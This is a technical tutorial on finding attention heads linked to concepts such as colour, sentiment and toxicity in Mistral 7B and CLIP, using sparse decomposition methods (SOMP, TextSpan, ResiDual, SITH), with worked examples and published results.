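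Writing the word list by hand gives the researcher the most control. Basile and colleagues compiled their own list of quantity words and took their colour and sentiment words from earlier research. For image classification, they used the class names. This list is complete by definition, but a prompt that asks the model to choose among the class names also puts them in the input. In Basile and colleagues' prompts, the image came before the class names, so the names could not affect the head outputs at the image patches. In a text-only task, an average of the head outputs over the whole prompt would include the outputs at the class names.

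Another model can write the list when nobody knows the right words. Basile and colleagues had Mistral Small 3.1 produce five keywords for each image without telling it the classification task. The resulting list describes the dataset more than any one concept, so it suits a search for heads that matter to a kind of image, but not for heads tied to colour.

A word list can be useful even if it is incomplete. To find heads linked to toxic language, Basile and colleagues had Llama 3.1 extract offensive words from Mistral's responses. They used some of the words to select heads, flipped the sign of those heads, and counted how often the remaining words appeared. With 32 heads flipped, the held-out words became 28% rarer on one set of prompts and 44% rarer on another. With eight heads, the reductions were 0% and 20%. The selected heads evidently affected more than the words used to select them.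 Holding out words doesn't replace holding out prompts, because the two guard against different kinds of overfitting. Basile and colleagues also warn that incomplete or noisy lists can bias the selection towards spurious concepts.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the effect of the list more directly, using text descriptions instead of single words. They replaced the outputs of CLIP's late heads with reconstructions and measured how well the model still classified images. A pool of 3,498 descriptions from ChatGPT worked better than the same number of common English words, however many descriptions they allowed per head. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the image classes did even better with only a few descriptions per head, but its advantage nearly disappeared at 60 per head.

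They built the smaller pool partly by looking at early results and asking ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they saw, including colours and letters. This improves coverage, but it also gives the algorithm more ways to describe a head in terms of colour. A researcher who extends a list this way should stop changing it before the final ranking and repeat the ranking on new inputs.

### Words of several tokens

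A common word such as "red" usually has its own row in the unembedding matrix. It often has several, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with a leading space or a capital letter. A rarer word may have no row of its own, in which case the model produces it as several tokens.

Putting all the pieces of a word into the dictionary can make SOMP select heads unrelated to the concept. Basile and colleagues found this with Gemma 3, where the sentiment list led SOMP to select heads that specialise in writing individual letters. If the pieces include single letters, the dictionary contains letter directions, which explain a letter-writing head better than any other directions do. The researchers solved the problem by restricting the list to single-token words.

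Using only a word's first token keeps long words in the list, but it merges words that start with the same token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested pairs of concepts that share a first token. A direction based on that token gives both concepts the same score, so it cannot separate them. The paper compared this approach with averaging all the tokens and with a method that derives one direction for the whole concept. The whole-concept method retained information that distinguished the concepts. For a concept made up mostly of long words, a vector built from examples may therefore work better than a word list.

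Single-token lists are the safest option for ordinary words, but they over-represent short, common ones. Vocabularies also differ between models, so removing multi-token words from the same list can leave different words for each model. A comparison between models should use only words that are single tokens in all of them.

### Layer normalisation and row length

In Mistral 7B, the final normalisation divides the stream by its root-mean-square size $s$ and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. If $\gamma$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, a head's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

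$$u_t \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot a_{l,h}}{s} = \frac{(\gamma \odot u_t) \cdot a_{l,h}}{s}$$

The model therefore reads the head's output along $\gamma \odot u_t$ rather than the raw row $u_t$. Multiplying the gains into the dictionary corrects this. Some software already does so when it loads a model, and applying the gains twice would also be wrong. Dividing each row of the head matrix by $s$ also keeps inputs with unusually large final streams from being over- or underweighted relative to their effect on the logits.

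CLIP's normalisation also subtracts the average of the vector's entries and adds a learned constant. Gandelsman and colleagues recorded the average and the scale during each run, folded the gains into CLIP's final projection, and divided the remaining constant equally among the terms of their sum. Gemma 3 needs one more correction because it normalises the heads' combined output before adding it to the stream. A head's output must include that rescaling to represent what the head adds.

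The length of the dictionary rows also matters, because SOMP picks at each step the row with the largest dot products with what remains of the head matrix, and a dot product grows with the length of the row. For a head output of length 1, a row of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 gives a dot product of 1.0, while a row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.8. SOMP picks the first row, although it explains 25% of the output's squared length and the second explains 64%. Scaling all rows to length 1 prevents this, but with the full vocabulary it also gives more weight to short rows, which may belong to tokens that hardly ever appeared in training.

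Once SOMP has picked a row, the row's length no longer matters, because the least-squares fit can rescale it. Basile and colleagues typically ran 50 steps, so SOMP can use every token in a list of fewer than 50, and row length then has no effect on the explained share or the ranking of heads. Row length can still change the order in which SOMP picks the words, and therefore the short lists that researchers use to label a head.

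Basile and colleagues do not say whether they scaled the rows or subtracted the mean from the head outputs. Maiorca, a co-author, does not say either in his later account of the method, and the pseudocode in both works includes neither step. This leaves the method ambiguous, because Basile and colleagues rank heads by "variance explained", which Gandelsman and colleagues define with the mean removed. Anyone reproducing the ranking would need to check both points in the released code.

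### Checklist before decomposing

- State whether the search is for heads that write the concept's words or heads that respond to the concept in the input. Read the last prompt token for the former and the concept's own tokens for the latter.
- Count how many inputs carry the concept, and add more if they are only a few per cent.
- Give positive and negative inputs the same opening, format and approximate length.
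- Set aside separate inputs for ranking heads, choosing their number and reporting the result.
- If averaging over tokens, leave out the start token and fixed instructions, and compare the ranking with one from a single position.
- Print the token or tokens behind every word on the list, including versions with a leading space or capital letter, and remove fragments and single letters.
- Hold back some of the concept's words for the final test, and prepare an unrelated list with the same number of tokens.
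- Check whether the software has already folded the normalisation gains into the unembedding matrix.
- Record whether the rows have length 1 and whether the head outputs are centred.

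## Decomposing the head outputs and ranking the heads

Each head now has a matrix of outputs, with one row per input. The next step is to rebuild that matrix as closely as possible from a few directions with known meanings. Basile and colleagues do this with SOMP. They run it over the whole vocabulary to get a short list of words that describe a head's outputs, and over only one concept's words to score every head for that concept.

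The rows of the unembedding matrix serve as the dictionary, a fixed set of directions for describing other vectors. Each direction is called an atom. Every atom here corresponds to a token, so a researcher can read a list of atoms as a list of words.

### From matching pursuit to SOMP

The method comes from *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993), which broke signals into simple waveforms from a redundant dictionary, meaning one with more waveforms than are needed to build any signal. The unembedding matrix of Mistral 7B is also redundant, with 32,000 rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the same head output can be written as many different combinations of rows.

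Finding the best short description is very hard. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, classify the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. There are more than $10^{160}$ ways to choose 50 rows out of 32,000. Matching pursuit settles for a reasonably good description by choosing one atom at a time. It computes the dot product of the signal with every atom, takes the atom with the largest absolute value, subtracts that atom times its dot product, and repeats the search on the remainder. (The papers call the remainder the "residual", which has nothing to do with the residual stream.)

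Matching pursuit works badly when atoms overlap. Take the vector $(3,1,0)$ and the atoms $d_1=(1,0,0)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8,0)$. Matching pursuit first subtracts $3d_1$, which leaves $(0,1,0)$. It then subtracts $0.8d_3$, which leaves $(-0.48,0.36,0)$, and part of that lies along $d_1$ again. Each further step shortens the remainder by 40%, so it never reaches zero, even though $2.25d_1+1.25d_3$ equals the vector exactly.

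Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, fixed this by using least squares to recompute the coefficients of all the chosen atoms after each choice. The remainder is then at right angles to every atom chosen so far, so the algorithm never needs to return to one. It finds $2.25d_1+1.25d_3$ in two steps. The refit adds computation to each step, but the total can be higher or lower than for plain matching pursuit. In one of their tests, with a dictionary of 351 atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit took three to eight times as much computation as plain matching pursuit to reach the same error. In another, where three atoms were enough to build the signal, plain matching pursuit took about 20 times as much.

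SOMP extends orthogonal matching pursuit to many signals. It chooses one set of atoms for all the signals but lets each signal combine them in its own proportions. A colour head might write mostly "yellow" for a banana and mostly "red" for a tomato, and SOMP would describe both outputs with the same short list of atoms. Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss introduced the algorithm in a conference paper, *Simultaneous sparse approximation via greedy pursuit*, and gave the full account in *Algorithms for Simultaneous Sparse Approximation Part I* (2005, published in a journal in 2006). Chen and Huo arrived at the same algorithm independently.

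There is some evidence that pooling signals helps. Tropp and colleagues added noise to combinations of two to four atoms, in 256 dimensions, and gave SOMP between two and six noisy copies of each. SOMP recovered the atoms better with more copies, whatever the noise level. But the copies of each combination shared all their atoms. In a different test, each signal had its own atoms, so a short common list could cover only some of them. A head that writes a different country for every question is probably closer to the second case.

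### The algorithm step by step

Let $X$ be the matrix of one head's outputs on $n$ inputs, and let $D$ be the dictionary with rows $d_1, d_2, \dots$ SOMP looks for a set $S$ of $k$ atoms, and a matrix $W$ with one coefficient per input and chosen atom, that make the error

$$\|X - W D_S\|_F^2$$

small. Here $D_S$ contains only the chosen rows of $D$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The procedure is:

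1. Start with no atoms and set the remainder $R$ equal to $X$.
2. For each atom, compute its dot product with every row $r_i$ of the remainder and add up the absolute values. Choose the atom with the largest sum, $\arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_j \cdot r_i|$.
3. Add it to $S$ and refit all the coefficients: $W = \arg\min_W \|X - W D_S\|_F$.
4. Compute the new remainder, $R = X - W D_S$.
5. Return to step 2, unless the stopping rule applies.

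Tropp and colleagues list three stopping rules. SOMP can stop after a fixed number of steps, when the remainder is small enough, or when no atom has a large enough sum in step 2. Basile and colleagues use a fixed number of steps, typically 50, so each head's output is approximated with the same number of the concept's words. With the second rule, heads could instead be scored by how few of the concept's words are needed to explain, say, half of their output.

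Anyone implementing the method should follow the formulas in the main text of Basile and colleagues rather than the pseudocode in their appendix. The pseudocode refits before including the atom it has just chosen, so if followed literally, it would choose every atom twice, and 50 steps would produce 25 atoms. Maiorca prints a corrected version of the pseudocode.

The sum of absolute values in step 2 favours atoms that contribute a little to many inputs. Suppose that, over ten questions, the row for "France" has a dot product of 5 with one output and 0 with the others, while the row for "the" has a dot product of 1 with all ten. The sums are 5 and 10, so SOMP selects "the". With squares, the sums would be 25 and 10, and it would select "France". For atoms of length 1, the sum of squares equals the amount of the outputs' total squared length that the atom explains on the first step, so in this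 example SOMP selects the atom that explains less.

Tropp and colleagues prefer absolute values when the same atoms suit all the signals, but think squares may work better when the signals need somewhat different atoms. Worst-case results by Chen and Huo favour absolute values, though Tropp and colleagues note that these results don't prove that absolute values are better. Squares seem worth trying for describing heads on a broad set of questions, where any one country is rare.

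The theory gives little assurance that SOMP will find the best words in a vocabulary. For a list of $T$ atoms, the guarantee of Tropp and colleagues holds only if the absolute cosines between any atom and any $T$ others add up to less than 0.5. Two rows with a cosine of 0.5, perhaps those for "red" and "Red", break this condition. Even if all the atoms are orthogonal, the proof allows an error $\sqrt{1+nT}$ times the smallest possible one, which is 158 times for 500 inputs and 50 atoms. Tropp and colleagues call this bound far too pessimistic, and SOMP did much better in their simulations, but those used dictionaries with much less overlap than a vocabulary is likely to have.

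### A worked example

Suppose the stream had three dimensions and the dictionary three atoms, $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0,1,0)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8,0)$. On three inputs, head A writes $(3,1,0)$, $(2,0,1)$ and $(4,1,1)$. The sums from step 2 are:

| Atom | Before any choice | After fitting $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 9 | 0 |
| $d_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $d_3$ | 7 | 1.6 |

SOMP chooses $d_1$ first and removes its component from each vector, which leaves $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Now $d_2$ has the largest sum, so SOMP chooses it next. Ranking the atoms by the first column would also put $d_1$ first, but it would put $d_3$ second, even though 5.4 of the 7 points for $d_3$ come from its first coordinate, which $d_1$ already covers.

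The squared lengths of the three outputs add up to 33. With $d_1$ alone, the fit explains 29/33 of this, or 88%. Adding $d_2$ raises this to 31/33, or 94%. The remaining 2/33 lies along the third axis, which no atom covers. The pair $d_1$ and $d_3$ would also have explained 31/33, because all three atoms lie in the same plane. Removing $d_1$ before the second choice therefore changes which words appear on the list here, but not the score.

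Head B writes $(0,0,3)$, $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,2)$. Most of its output lies along the third axis, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ together explain only 2/19 of it, or 11%. Within the plane, the head writes exactly $d_1$ on one input and exactly $d_2$ on another. SOMP still chooses $d_3$ first, because $d_3$ partly matches both and so has a sum of 1.4, against 1 for each of the others. It then chooses $d_1$, and never chooses $d_2$. The first word that SOMP gives for a real head may likewise be one that partly matches several words the head writes on different inputs.

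So far the fit has included each head's average output. Subtracting the average first changes the result dramatically:

| Share explained by $d_1$ and $d_2$ | Mean kept | Mean removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Head B | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Head A looks almost nine times as specialised as head B when the mean is kept, but the two are fairly close when it is removed. This is because the average output makes up about 90% of the total squared length in both heads, so the first column mostly measures where the average points. Head A's average points mainly along $d_1$, while head B's points mainly along the third axis. Only the second column measures what changes from one input to the next. Removing the mean also changes the order in which SOMP chooses head A's atoms, so that $d_3$ comes first and $d_1$ second.

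Which column to use depends on the intervention. Basile and colleagues test their selected heads by flipping the sign of the whole output, including the mean, so the share with the mean kept fits that test better. Mean ablation removes only the part that varies across inputs, so the share with the mean removed is a better guide to which heads it will affect. Computing both takes almost no extra work once the outputs are on disk. A head that scores high only with the mean kept probably writes the same concept-like vector whatever the input.

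### One step on one input

With a single input, $X$ has one row, and the dot products in step 2 are the same numbers that the Logit Lens sorts. The Logit Lens is therefore nearly equivalent to one step of matching pursuit, with two differences. First, the Logit Lens lists the tokens with the highest values, whereas matching pursuit takes the largest absolute value. If a head's highest logit is 5, for "table", and it gives "red" a logit of −8, the Logit Lens puts "table" at the top and matching pursuit chooses "red". Second, matching pursuit and SOMP as originally defined use atoms of length 1, while the Logit Lens uses the rows at their original length.

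### Describing a head and scoring it

To describe a head, Basile and colleagues run SOMP with the whole vocabulary and look at the first few tokens. To score it for a concept, they keep only the rows for the concept's words, run SOMP again, and calculate the share of the output that the fit explains:

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{\|X - W D_S\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

This version keeps the mean. The other version starts by subtracting the average row from every row of $X$. The researcher then sorts the heads by their shares and keeps the top 8, 16 or 32.

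In 50 steps, SOMP can use every word on a list of up to 50 words, so an ordinary least-squares fit gives the same share for such a list without SOMP. The step-by-step search affects the result only for longer lists and for the full vocabulary.

The two uses can give conflicting results for the same head. A head might have no colour word among its first five tokens and still get a high colour score, because the rows for other words overlap with the rows for colours. Conversely, two colour words could top the list but explain only a few per cent of a head whose output is spread over many words. A word's position on the list does not show how much it explains, so it is useful to record the explained share after each step.

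Searching the full vocabulary also takes far more computation. With 500 inputs, one selection step over 32,000 rows takes about 65 billion multiplications per head, compared with about 80 million for a list of 40 words. It therefore makes sense to score all 1,024 heads with the concept's words and use the full vocabulary to describe only the heads near the top. These descriptions also help check the word list. If a head ranks high for colours but the first tokens in its description are all punctuation marks, there is probably a problem with the list.

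### Four heads in Mistral 7B

Basile and colleagues illustrate the difference between SOMP and the Logit Lens with four heads. They again averaged each head's output over each trivia prompt. Because the Logit Lens works on one output at a time, they stored its top five tokens for each question and then took the five most frequent. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L18.H27 is the 28th head in the 19th layer. Basile and colleagues chose the labels.

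| Head | First five tokens from SOMP | Five most frequent Logit Lens tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L18.H27, "Politics" | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| L24.H20, "Nationality" | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L25.H14, "Months" | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
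| L30.H28, "Numbers" | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The Logit Lens gives more repetitive lists than SOMP. Four of the five tokens it gives for the nationality head are forms of "America" or "American". The entries that appear twice are presumably separate tokens, with and without a leading space. SOMP avoids most of this repetition because fitting "American" also removes most of what "Americans" would have explained.

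The choice of method changes the likely label for L18.H27. Four of the five tokens in the Logit Lens list concern COVID-19, which suggests a pandemic head. The SOMP list contains COVID, three American politicians and the Soviet Union, which suggests a broader subject, perhaps politics, although that label is still a guess based on five words.

The Logit Lens lists, which Basile and colleagues regard as noisier, may also contain real information. The letters listed for the number head do look like noise, but "Sunday" and "breakfast" are less obviously wrong for the months head because both relate to time. That head may handle times and dates in general, with months as its most common subject. More inputs about weekdays and mealtimes would help settle this.

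SOMP also differs from the Logit Lens list in two ways at once. It removes each chosen atom before choosing the next, and it pools all the questions, while the Logit Lens list keeps only five tokens per question, so a token that always comes sixth never counts. Comparing SOMP with a ranking of all the tokens by their sums before the first choice, as in the first column of the table for head A, would isolate the effect of removing atoms. The evidence would also be stronger if Basile and colleagues had given lists for randomly chosen heads instead of four examples with clear themes.

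### Heads that suppress the concept

The explained share does not depend on sign. Suppose one head always adds the row for "red" to the stream and another always subtracts it. Both get a colour score of 100% because a least-squares fit allows negative coefficients, even though the first head makes the model more likely to write "red" and the second makes it less likely.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines heads of the second kind, called "negative heads", in GPT-2 Small. They lower the scores of words that have already appeared in the text, and one of them also seems to suppress words related in meaning to the earlier ones. The paper offers several possible reasons for such heads to form. Early heads may learn to copy words too readily, and negative heads may correct for this. In models that use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them, the direct path from input to output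 also favours repeating the current token, which a negative head could counteract. The researchers found the strongest examples in GPT-2 Small and the Stanford GPT models, which all share the matrix this way, but negative heads also appear in models that don't.

On texts full of colour words, a negative head would write "red" with a negative coefficient whenever "red" had appeared earlier, and it could easily rank among the top colour heads. That ranking is not exactly a mistake, since the head is related to colours, but flipping its sign would make the model use more colour words and partly cancel the effect of flipping the heads that promote them.

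The simplest way to find heads that suppress a concept is to average the dot products between each head's outputs and the concept's rows, without subtracting the mean from the outputs. A clearly negative average indicates suppression. The coefficients in $W$ are less reliable because they depend on which other atoms are in the fit. For example, when the output $(0.2,1,0)$ is fitted with the atoms $d_1$ and $d_3$, the coefficient of $d_1$ is −0.55, although the output's dot product with $d_1$ is positive.

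The same check helps with interpreting the published token lists. SOMP alone cannot show whether L24.H20 promotes "American" or suppresses it. The Logit Lens ranks tokens by their highest logits, and "American" is among its most frequent results, so the head probably promotes the token rather than suppressing it.

### Long lists and chance

A longer word list almost always produces a higher score. Even random directions cover, on average, $k/4096$ of the squared length of any vector in a 4,096-dimensional space, where $k$ is the number of directions and the fit uses all of them. This is 0.24% for 10 directions, 1.2% for 50 and 4.9% for 200. A score of 3% would therefore be well above the random average for a list of 20 words but below it for a list of 200. This doesn't distort a ranking of heads that all use the same list, but it would be misleading to call a head "more about sentiment than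 colour" if the sentiment list is ten times as long.

The average is also too low a threshold for judging the top-ranked head. For a single vector and 50 random directions, the share typically differs from 1.2% by about a quarter of a percentage point, so the highest of 1,024 unrelated shares would be around 2%. Chance raises the share much more when SOMP can choose its atoms. By a rough calculation, the best 50 out of 32,000 random directions would explain more than a tenth of a single vector. Shares from the full vocabulary are therefore not comparable with shares from a concept's own list.

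Heads with one dominant output direction are more prone to extreme scores, because their scores depend largely on whether the word list contains something close to that direction. When a head's output spreads over many directions, good and bad matches tend to average out. Maiorca measured how much of a head's variance, with the mean removed, lies along its most important direction. In the vision transformers he studied, the figure was about 50% in the first layers and about 10% in the last. Language models may show a different pattern across layers, but the problem applies to any head with one dominant direction.

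Unlike random directions, the unembedding rows of real words usually share a component, and a head that writes along it will score well for any list of words, whether they are colours or tools. To the extent that this component is the same for every token, writing along it raises all the logits equally and has no direct effect on the model's predictions. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from every atom removes this component from the dictionary.

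Random word lists give a better baseline than $k/4096$. The researcher draws perhaps 100 random lists of ordinary words, each with the same number of tokens as the concept's list, scores every head on each of them, and compares each head's concept score with its own random scores. For example, a head with a colour score of 4% and random scores below 1.5% is a much better candidate than a head with a colour score of 6% and random scores between 5% and 7%, which has no special connection to colours even if it ranks first.

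## Variants that use text descriptions or a head's weights

The idea of running SOMP on attention heads came from work on TextSpan, an algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues published in 2023 to describe heads in the image model CLIP with short sentences. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It can classify pictures without further training. The text network encodes a sentence for each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the picture's vector.

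In CLIP, sentence vectors serve as the dictionary, as unembedding rows do in a language model. The image network ends with a projection into the space it shares with the text network. Applying that projection to one head's output gives a vector that researchers can compare with the vector of any sentence. This allows a much wider choice of dictionary entries, such as "a sepia-toned photograph", which has a vector in CLIP but no row in an unembedding matrix.

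### How TextSpan works

Gandelsman and colleagues first checked which layers contribute directly to the final image vector in three sizes of CLIP (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H). In ViT-L, mean-ablating the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also made little difference, so they ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in those four layers. Earlier layers still matter, but mostly because later heads use their output.

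For each head, TextSpan starts with a matrix of the head's outputs on many ImageNet images and a pool of 3,498 encoded descriptions. It then works as follows:

1. Project every description onto the subspace that the head's outputs span. This keeps only the part of the description that the head can write.
2. Compute the dot product of each description with the head's output on every image.
3. Choose the description whose dot products have the highest variance across images.
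4. Remove that direction from the head's outputs and from all the descriptions.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is long enough.

The aim is to find a set $S$ of descriptions with a large explained variance,

$$V(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| P_S\,(c_k - \bar c) \right\|^2$$

where $c_k$ is the head's output on image $k$, $\bar c$ is its average over the $K$ images, and $P_S$ projects onto the chosen descriptions. The mean is removed here.

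*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) proved that TextSpan and SOMP choose the same atoms in the same order when they use the same dictionary and selection rule. TextSpan changes the dictionary as it goes, while SOMP leaves the dictionary alone and refits the coefficients. This difference doesn't affect the selection because SOMP's remainder is at right angles to the atoms chosen so far, so the part of a description that TextSpan removes in step 4 would have had a dot product of zero with the remainder anyway.

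SOMP selects by the sum of absolute dot products, whereas TextSpan selects by the variance of the dot products. In the earlier example, SOMP chose "the", which fits ten outputs weakly, over "France", which fits one strongly. TextSpan chooses "France", because its variance is 2.25 and the variance for "the" is 0. Like any method that removes the mean, TextSpan gives no colour description to a head that adds the same colour vector to every image.

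Neither rule always chooses the atom that would explain the most. To do that, TextSpan would have to divide the variance by the squared length of what is left of the description after step 4. Without the division, a description that overlaps heavily with an earlier choice is rarely chosen, because little of its length is left. This probably helps keep near-duplicates off the list, but it also reduces the explained variance somewhat.

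### What TextSpan found in CLIP

Several of the 64 heads got lists with an obvious theme, such as shapes, letters or the number of objects, but others had no clear role. In ViT-L, at least four heads, two in layer 21 and two in layer 22, have lists whose first five descriptions are all about colour or tone. One list has charcoal grey, sepia, a white backdrop, high-contrast black and white, and red. Another has blue, purple, pink and orange, followed by black and white. The researchers had added extra colour descriptions to the pool, which made such lists easier to produce.

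When the researchers rebuilt the output of each of the 64 heads from 60 descriptions and mean-ablated everything else, the model classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Ablating the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, so the descriptions account for only part of the drop.

However, this result is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems. The output of a head in ViT-L spans at most 64 dimensions, and step 1 restricts the descriptions to those same dimensions. Any 60 independent directions in that space cover nearly all of it, whatever their labels mean. The comparison with random directions is better evidence, because ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than random directions at every list length from 10 to 60.

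The most convincing test used the labels to change the model's behaviour. Waterbirds is a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to go by the background, so they often misclassify a landbird in front of a lake. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked by hand the heads that dealt with locations, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads. They report the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

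| Model | Unmodified | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Each random ablation removed ten heads, and the baseline is demanding because it takes the best of five trials. In ViT-L, the baseline gained 10 points, while ablating the location heads gained 25. The location heads beat the baseline in all three models, but by only 5 or 6 points in the other two.

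In ViT-L, the ablation raised accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point where bird and background matched, as expected if the ablation removes information about the background and little else. The effect was less specific in ViT-H. Accuracy rose by 17 points for landbirds on water but fell by 7.5 points for waterbirds on water, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering "landbird".

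### Principal components instead of descriptions

A head's first principal component is the direction along which its outputs vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Principal components explain more variance than any other set of the same number of directions, and finding them requires no dictionary, but they don't come with text descriptions. TextSpan in effect searches for principal components among directions that have them.

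The 2024 ResiDual paper, which preceded *Head Pursuit* and shares its first two authors, tested how much of a head's role its first component captures. Basile and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit to describe that component of each of the 64 heads with five sentences from the same pool. They compared these with the five sentences TextSpan chose for the whole head. For the letters head (layer 22, head 8), the two lists were nearly identical, and their similarity was almost five standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the pool. For other heads the lists had little in common, which suggests that several components share the role.

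The first component can also depend on the token position. When the analysis of the same letters head was repeated at the image patches instead of the class token, the first component gave descriptions such as a natural landscape and an irregular shape. Individual letters appeared only in the second component, so keeping just one component per head would have missed them.

The paper's most useful experiment for locating a concept is a selection test. It keeps about 5% of the heads (roughly 19 out of 384 in ViT-L), chosen by how well each one alone classified labelled examples, and sets every other head and MLP to zero in the sum that makes up the final vector. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 73% with the selected heads, 70% with the complete model and 33% with the same number of random heads. On handwritten digits, the selected heads reached 85% and the complete model 54%. In the smaller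 version of the same model, the selected heads reached 65% and the complete model 67%.

A small set of heads can hold most of the information a classification task needs, and the other heads can reduce performance. The test covers only direct contributions, because earlier heads and MLPs could still affect the selected heads.

The method that gives the paper its name changes the strength of individual components. For a head output $a$ with average $\mu$ and principal components $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, it computes

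$$a' = \sum_i \lambda_i \,\big((a - \mu)\cdot \phi_i\big)\, \phi_i$$

and learns the weights $\lambda_i$ from labelled examples. It treats the MLP outputs in the same way. Here is how the versions compare in ViT-L, on average over the ten datasets:

| Method | Trained weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 70% |
| ResiDual on all heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 92% |
| ResiDual on the main components of the heads | 13,200 | 91% |
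| Linear map of the final vector | 590,000 | 91% |
| ResiDual on the final vector only | 768 | 84% |

Adjusting components head by head works better than adjusting the components of the final vector, probably because summing the heads' outputs mixes information that was separate. But ResiDual needs labelled data to find a concept. For colour heads, this would be images labelled by colour, and the learned weights would show which components help distinguish those labels. A component can help even if it has no simple description.

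### Singular vectors of the value-output matrix

All of these methods need inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) introduces SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which describes CLIP heads from their weights alone.

A head's value matrix and output matrix multiply together into one value-output matrix, $W_{VO}$, which determines what the head writes for whatever it reads. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions:

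$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

If $\bar x$ is the attention-weighted average of the normalised stream vectors that the head reads, its output is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(\bar x \cdot u_i)\, v_i$$

For each pair $(u_i, v_i)$, the head measures how much of $u_i$ is in its input, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $v_i$. The $v_i$ are orthogonal to one another, as are the $u_i$. ViT-L has 64 such pairs per head, and 4,096 in its last four layers.

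SITH projects each $v_i$ into the space that CLIP's two networks share and describes it with a few entries from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million words and phrases. The simplest way to choose them would be to list the nearest entries, as earlier work on language models did, but a vector for "a red apple" might then get several entries about apples and none about red.

Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit handles this case better. It works like ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit but allows only positive coefficients, so every concept on the list adds to the vector and none cancels another. Its lists tend to be incoherent, however. SITH therefore uses a modified algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which gives each candidate concept $\gamma$ the score

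$$\text{score}(\gamma) = r\cdot\gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma' \in S} \gamma\cdot\gamma'$$

where $r$ is the part of the singular vector not yet explained and $S$ is the set of concepts chosen so far. The second term is the candidate's average similarity to those concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. After each choice, COMP refits the non-negative coefficients.

Suppose "pink red" is already on the list and $\lambda$ is 0.3. "Telephone" has a dot product of 0.20 with the remainder and a similarity of 0.1 to "pink red". The corresponding values for "scarlet" are 0.15 and 0.5. Ordinary pursuit chooses "telephone" because it has the larger dot product. COMP scores "telephone" at 0.23 and "scarlet" at 0.30, so it chooses "scarlet".

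To compare the methods, Gentile and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each singular vector and its reconstruction, and had GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. Lists of nearest entries were coherent but gave poor reconstructions, and making them longer barely helped. Non-negative pursuit gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists. COMP fell between the two and offered the best compromise. The coherence rating is a weak test of COMP, though, because the algorithm selects for coherence. If a singular vector combines two unrelated things, a coherent list leaves one of them out.

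In the plots for layers 20 to 22 in the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, the reconstructions reach a cosine similarity of at most about 0.7, even with 50 concepts. A cosine of 0.7 means the concepts cover about half of the vector's squared length. Reconstructions were best in the last layer and worse in earlier ones, perhaps because the final projection fits earlier layers less well or because those layers hold simpler visual features that ConceptNet has few words for.

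Replacing all the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions nevertheless barely changed accuracy on four classification datasets. Gentile and colleagues take this to mean that what the reconstructions miss is mostly noise. The other layers could also be making up for the loss, since the test changed only the last layer.

SITH and TextSpan often give the same head the same theme, which is encouraging because one uses only weights and the other only outputs. Both teams studied the same version of ViT-L:

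| Head | TextSpan descriptions | SITH concepts for one singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| L20.H4 | a pair of subjects, five subjects, a trio of friends | two girls, doublepack, two combatants |
| L21.H11 | Arizona desert; Alberta, Canada; Rio de Janeiro | ocean beach, surf culture, San Diego |
| L22.H3 | legs, a jacket, a helmet | frieze pants, short pantlegs, curtains |
| L22.H7 | winter wonderland, springtime blooms, autumn leaves | late December, winterwear, barren trees in winter |

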